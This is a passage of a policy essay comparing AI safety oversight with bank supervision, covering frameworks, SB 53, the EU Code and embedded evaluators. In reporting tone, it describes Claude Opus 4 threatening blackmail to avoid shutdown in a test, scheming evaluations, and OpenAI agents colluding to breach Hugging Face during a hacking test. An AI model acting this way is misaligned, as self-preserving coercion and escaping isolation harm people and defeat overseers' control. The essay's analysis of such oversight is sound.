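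OpenAI then decided both that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough to start the release on September 3. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The first decision brought restrictions on a product OpenAI wanted to sell, which is evidence that developers don't always skew their results to look safe. Self-interest could more easily have influenced the second, because OpenAI wrote both the scale and the list of protections that each level requires. By contrast, a bank whose model showed more risk had to hold more capital under a formula that supervisors had written.

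### Changing the yardstick

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports in place of the old structure.

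A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the less careful ones will build the most advanced models, and the public may be no safer. But the pledge mattered most when competition was fierce, because companies are then most tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

The new laws would require developers to disclose such a change but would not prevent it. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that has signed the EU Code must record how and why it changed its framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. A developer in California therefore may not quietly break its framework, but it may replace it with a weaker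 one if it does so openly. The EU is somewhat stricter because the new framework must still be state of the art and show that the risks are acceptable.

Developers can have good reasons to revise their frameworks often. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, using versions that all date from between April and September 2025. Models and tests were changing quickly, so a framework left unchanged since 2023 would have been a poor guide. But it is hard for a regulator to tell whether a revision updates a framework or weakens it when the developer knows much more about the models and tests.

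### How closely this resembles banks' internal models

When supervisors let banks use value at risk (VaR) to calculate capital, they kept several important choices for themselves. AI regulators have kept fewer.

| | Banks' trading models, 1996 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How rare a loss the measure must cover | Supervisors: 99 percent of ten-day periods | Developer's own tiers |
| Margin for error | Supervisors: multiply by at least 3 | Developer's own margin, which must be "appropriate" |
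| Check against events | Count the days on which losses exceeded the estimate | Monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents |
| Result of a bad score | More capital, by formula | More safeguards, or no release, as the developer judges |

In this respect the Code is closer to pre-commitment, the rival plan under which each bank would have named its own maximum loss. Under California's law, a developer likewise names its own limits and pays a fine if it ignores them. Gumerlock's objection to the banks' version also applies, because the fine is for breaking a promise and a developer can avoid it by promising less.

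Hellwig's complaint that supervisors depended on the banks' own measurements also applies to AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a similar argument that agencies without enough expertise in new technologies turn to industry experts. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly rely on old, general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. Those laws are harder for one industry to shape, but they mainly compensate people after the damage, which is a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

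Kwak thought that officials deferred to bankers partly because famous economists backed the new mathematics. AI testing also has its own technical vocabulary and credentials. The Code suggests a doctorate, recognized publications or three years of relevant work as qualifications for testers. It defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best available. Under that definition, methods that miss a danger can still count as best practice if every developer misses it. The SEC's staff used uncomfortably similar reasoning when they defended Bear Stearns's stress scenarios as consistent with industry practice.

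The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because the Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as research and technology that go beyond best practice. This gives a regulator grounds to ask the industry for more than it already does. But the regulator needs to know the research well enough to identify what the industry is missing, and many of the people who know it best work for developers.

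The same few ideas also spread from one document to the next. J.P. Morgan helped make VaR a common standard by giving its method away in 1994. METR (2025) put its framework template in the public domain but warned that the template is not necessarily METR's idea of a good framework. METR does not sell AI models, so its motives differ from J.P. Morgan's. Shared wording saves small companies a lot of work and makes frameworks easier to compare, but it also makes them more likely to have the same gaps.

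### What capability thresholds leave out

VaR did not measure how large the losses beyond its cut-off could be. Capability thresholds have a different gap because they cover only what the model can do, not the rest of the risk. AI Frontiers notes that companies usually compare test results with a threshold instead of estimating the actual risk.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try a certain kind of attack, and one in a thousand succeeds. A new model raises the success rate to three in a thousand, so expected successful attacks rise from one to three a year. If the model is also free and easy to use, and 10,000 people try, the expected number is 30. The capability test detects the higher success rate but misses the tenfold increase in attempts, which matters more in this example.

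Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended quantifying expected harm where possible, as nuclear safety and aviation do, and using systematic judgment where it is not. The Code partly follows this approach by requiring developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it accepts ratings such as "moderate", which are hard to prove wrong.

Thresholds for catastrophe also leave out harm spread across many small incidents. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 families in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the law's $1 billion threshold. The law also counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid would seem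 to fall outside the definition, although this is one of the dangers OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover.

Critics think such omissions suit the industry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, the experts described companies setting the agenda, including by supplying default standards and measurement methods that do not reflect the public interest. They also worried about rules that emphasize some goals too much and neglect others. Under the Code, discrimination and privacy seem the most likely to be neglected, because they are on its wider list of risks but not among the four compulsory ones. The interviews provide informed opinions, but they cannot show that different people would have written a different list.

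Developers have reasons for the narrow focus. They can test what a model can do before they release it, but how many people will misuse it depends on the outside world. A mass killing cannot be undone, so it makes sense to prepare for one. Laws already cover discrimination and fraud, with courts and agencies to enforce them. The AI Act also constrained the drafters of the Code, because it limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, and even a simple hiring tool can discriminate.

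These reasons work less well for persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but dropped it from the April 2025 version, saying it would address the risk by other means, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Three months later the EU's experts made harmful manipulation one of their four compulsory risks, so the drafters plainly did not copy the industry's list on this point. A developer that signs the Code must now set a threshold for manipulation whether or not its own framework has one.

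### Where the comparison with banks fails

Before 2008, bankers told their supervisors that new products made the financial system safer. AI developers often say their own products add risk, as OpenAI did with Astra. An official who adopted a developer's views might therefore be more worried about AI than the public is.

Such warnings can still serve the company. Stigler would have suspected that firms exaggerate dangers to get rules that keep out new competitors. SB 53 does not fit this well, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A new company that trains a very large model has to publish a short report on it and disclose serious incidents, but does not need a framework. Warnings could also help developers persuade officials that only the companies understand the technology well enough to judge it. That would look much more like cultural capture,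 but it would be hard to tell whether the companies were right.

AI regulators also have much less data than bank regulators had. Banks had decades of records on defaults and price changes, so economists could check a bank's estimates against what happened, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig did in Germany. No AI model has caused anything close to a catastrophe as California defines it, so nobody can count how often a threshold for biological weapons turned out to be too high. This partly excuses regulators for borrowing the developers' measures, because no better ones were available. It also means that a bad measure could last a long time before anyone noticed.

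Finally, capture requires a regulator with enough power to be worth influencing. American banking agencies could stop a bank from paying dividends or close it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but SB 53 gives it no power to block a release. The maximum fine for a violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. If the industry shaped this law, it did so mostly before there was a regulator to influence.

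Governments have also kept one measure that, like a leverage ratio, is crude but hard for developers to manipulate: the amount of computing used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. These thresholds determine only which models the rules cover, not whether those models are safe. They also become outdated quickly. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the threshold.

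### What the EU can demand since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has let it do four things:

- order a developer to hand over documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code;
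- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

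The Commission's power to evaluate models could change the answers to the last two questions. If it designs a test for cyberattacks and runs it on every advanced model, it will have its own measure of risk, as the Federal Reserve has had since 2009. It could also check whether a developer's threshold was sensible. In October 2026 these powers were two months old, and it was too early to tell how the Commission would use them.

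Much depends on staff, and in July 2025 the chairs recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. If the unit oversaw 5 to 15 developers, it would have roughly 7 to 20 people for each, compared with the three whom the SEC assigned to each investment bank. The chairs praised the office's existing staff but said they were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They advised the Commission to copy the UK's institute, which pays technical experts far more than usual government salaries and has recruited them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

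## 2024 to 2026: industry influence on AI oversight and the safeguards against it

The AI Office needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for developers or used to. If Kwak is right, hiring them could bring the industry's assumptions into government along with its expertise. Three studies have looked for industry influence on AI policy, using interviews, news articles and public comments. None measured whether contact with a developer changed any regulator's beliefs.

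### What the three studies found

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They found some interviewees through people they knew, and approached nobody who then worked for a company developing such models. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The most common answers, as counted in Wei and colleagues' published version, were these:

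| Kind of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university labs that can't afford the computers to study large models |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
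| Status | 7 | Legislators wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Showing people a list makes them more likely to name what is on it, so the order of the answers is more informative than the totals. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak thought bank regulators identified with banks. This is only weak evidence against the identity part of his theory, because the experts had hardly any AI regulators to describe in early 2024.

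The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts by defining the public interest, and the interviewees did not share a definition. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", such as ignoring or reinterpreting privacy and copyright law.

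The total depends heavily on what Birhane and colleagues counted. A company that breaks a privacy law may deserve a fine, but it has not captured the privacy regulator. The total also depends on which articles they read. They report that 25 came from a collection researchers had assembled because the articles dealt with capture, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters stories. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second.

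Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. One of their mechanisms, governments adopting the industry's framing, is close to cultural capture. But a news story can show only that an official made the same argument as a company, and the official may have held that view for years.

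The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested part of Wagner's idea of information capture. If companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, their comments on proposed rules should contain a lot of it. The study examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For a comment of average length, companies cited about four sources, while universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

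This is evidence against the crudest version of information capture, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes how its own unreleased model behaves may cite nothing and still tell the agency something nobody else can. Tran and colleagues also could not tell what effect the comments had, because many of the proposals had not led to a rule. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Neither study covers what companies said before an agency wrote its proposal, the stage that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought was potentially the most important.

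### Kwak's conditions at three AI authorities

Kwak expected cultural capture to be strong under five conditions, which can be applied to three government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers by agreement. The EU AI Office can demand access and impose fines.

**Similar people.** This condition fits the UK institute best, because it has recruited staff from leading developers. But working in an industry can also make people more suspicious of it, as it did with the former bankers at the Federal Reserve. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years. She told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. The British government worked with METR when it began testing AI systems.

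AI companies offer officials goals they can believe in, namely economic growth and an advantage over China. CAISI has "innovation" in its name, so its staff may see helping American developers as part of their job, much as the OCC saw promoting national banks as part of its own. Officials who fear a catastrophe could also come to see the more cautious developers as allies.

Status came up as a source of industry influence in seven interviews in Wei and colleagues' study. Some executives who opposed regulation told policymakers that the people who build AI don't fear it because they understand it. Now that several developers warn about their own models, policymakers' respect for them could instead increase support for regulation.

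**Relationships.** BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which relays an update from OpenAI, describes the company's voluntary agreements with the British and American bodies. From May 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week, using tools that were not public. By Kwak's reasoning, testers who deal with the same engineers every week will find it harder to embarrass them. They also have a practical reason to be tactful, since OpenAI can end a voluntary agreement. The AI Office needs OpenAI's goodwill less because it can require access by law.

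**Technical questions with no clear answer.** All three bodies meet this condition. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said that test results may reveal little about a model outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they become less accurate as AI systems get more complex. An official who thinks a developer's test is inadequate will often have no better accepted test to point to.

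These conditions make cultural capture possible, but the UK institute's published work shows little sign of it so far. The institute published results for GPT-6 Astra that were unflattering to OpenAI, even though it depended on the company for access to the model. But it published them only after the release had begun, when they were less useful.

### Influence from safety advocates

Some critics worry less about the companies than about people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and about those who fund them. This group is small and well connected. METR, for example, helped develop the first safety frameworks, has worked with the British government, and reviews developers' reports on their own risks. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If officials, evaluators and funders come from the same circle, they could share a mistake,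 as bankers and their supervisors did.

The UK institute has shown some independence from this group too. In July 2025 it criticized "scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly act against its users' or developers' wishes. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions, and led researchers to exaggerated conclusions. It compared them with 1970s studies that wrongly suggested chimpanzees had learned sign language.

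In one well-known example, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Most news coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly changed the scenario until they got it. In the researchers' defense, a deliberately extreme test can show what a model is capable of. But David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the institute's report showed that such tests were "designed to grab headlines". An institute that had simply absorbed the views of safety researchers would have been unlikely to publish a report that their opponents could use against them.

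According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI firms can benefit when technical arguments about safety steer regulators toward standards that companies follow voluntarily. This is plausible, since the frameworks that developers wrote in 2023 became the basis for later rules. But California has since made developers' promises legally enforceable, which a company hoping to keep them voluntary would not have wanted. A safety claim can also be true even if it helps the company that makes it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, safety advocates' influence would count as capture only if the industry had deliberately used it to move policy away from the public interest.

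### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. At the White House on September 29, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they agreed, among other steps, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. Each company has therefore negotiated its own terms with evaluators.

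Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the resident examiners at large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The argument for both is that outsiders miss a lot. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI. Testing a finished model from outside would not have found those flaws.

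METR has the closest arrangement so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that Anthropic had given six METR staff office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.

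| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The supervising agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Number and length of stay | Up to 50 at the OCC's largest banks in 2004; the New York Fed tries to move them every few years | Six | Six, for four months |
| What the public learns | Ratings stay secret | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
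| If the company ignores a problem | The agency can lower its rating or order changes | METR can publish | Apollo can publish |

An AI developer chooses its evaluators, so an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports may get fewer invitations. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, but it could not choose individual examiners. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

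Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Even the OTS, which depended heavily on Washington Mutual's fees, did not sell services jointly with the bank. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove this conflict but leave the company in control of access.

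One of OpenAI's four evaluators, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a good sign of independence. But Goodfire's assessment is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, so it is closer to consulting than to supervision.

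Short assignments make close friendships less likely but leave evaluators little time to learn how a company works. Transluce, another of OpenAI's evaluators, has only six weeks for its first assessment. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams. He is right that six people cannot check everything, but he may be underrating a small team, since one METR employee found weaknesses in three weeks.

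Publication was the hardest point to settle. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports.

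Anthropic's terms had become more generous by October 15. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Newer evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. SecureBio's own principles do not allow developers to redact its results to hide unfavorable findings, so they will conflict with Anthropic's terms if Anthropic withholds approval because it dislikes a result.

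OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

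Even with these limits, the right to publish is the greatest advantage embedded evaluators have over bank examiners. The OTS criticized Washington Mutual's lending for five years without telling depositors or investors, so the bank faced little outside pressure to improve. Evaluators cannot order a developer to do anything, but they can warn its customers, regulators and competitors.

### Who sets the questions

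In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, OpenAI (2025) described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about safety. This is useful, but an evaluator that only checks the company's claims may miss risks that the company overlooked or did not ask it to examine, even if it is free to publish its findings.

METR's first assessment under the November agreement covers one large training run at OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within that assessment, but it had proposed a broader survey of misbehavior. Thezvi argues that the four agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system and can speak only to certain staff. None of the agreements includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. These criticisms are fair, though OpenAI had no legal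 duty to let the evaluators in and calls these assessments a first phase.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. But Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less, even when they work on site.

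### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

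The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits because they noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. This is good evidence that close contact helps oversight, since investigators working only from documents OpenAI had selected might never have found the gaps.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report by METR and Redwood, who also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they admitted that in some drafting and redaction decisions they had considered whether a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

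METR's concern was similar to that of the New York Fed examiner who worried about discouraging Goldman Sachs from disclosing its deals. But Goldman had a legal duty to answer him, while METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. METR's caution is therefore easier to justify, and dependence on OpenAI explains it better than sympathy does. The report still embarrassed OpenAI, but outsiders cannot know how much harsher it would have been if the investigators had not needed the company's cooperation.

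METR has also judged developers' redactions. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. For a later review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Readers have to trust METR's judgment, but that is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

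Some important decisions still get no independent check before release. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risks, criticizes the company for disclosing no independent review of its nonpublic evidence. It calls for such a review because Anthropic's judgment relied largely on subjective evidence.

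### Proposed safeguards

Wei and colleagues listed possible remedies for different kinds of industry influence, but for shared identity, relationships and status they offered no specific remedy and called for more research. Their general advice was to build independently funded technical expertise in government and civil society. This would help with most kinds of influence, because officials who can run their own tests rely less on a developer's. Birhane and colleagues drew on experience with the tobacco, drug and oil industries to suggest independent audits and binding rules for dealings between governments and companies.

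More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' open letter. Besides limits on other business, it calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. On October 14 METR proposed that developers also let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose what they could not see. Private interviews would matter a great deal because the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators work.

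Companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare developers the way bank supervisors compare banks in horizontal reviews. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could make some comparisons if its agreements allow staff to share what they learn.

None of these measures would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The EU is best placed to change that, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model and require the developer to give them access. It would also have to decide how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and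 warns that evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

The evaluators would also need funding. A government could charge all developers a fee and hire the evaluators itself, so that no company paid its own examiner directly. But the EU's drafters expected their safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies. If those companies paid equally, each would supply between about 7 and 20 percent of the budget. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's budget. Public money would avoid this dependence but expose evaluators to politicians who want lighter oversight.
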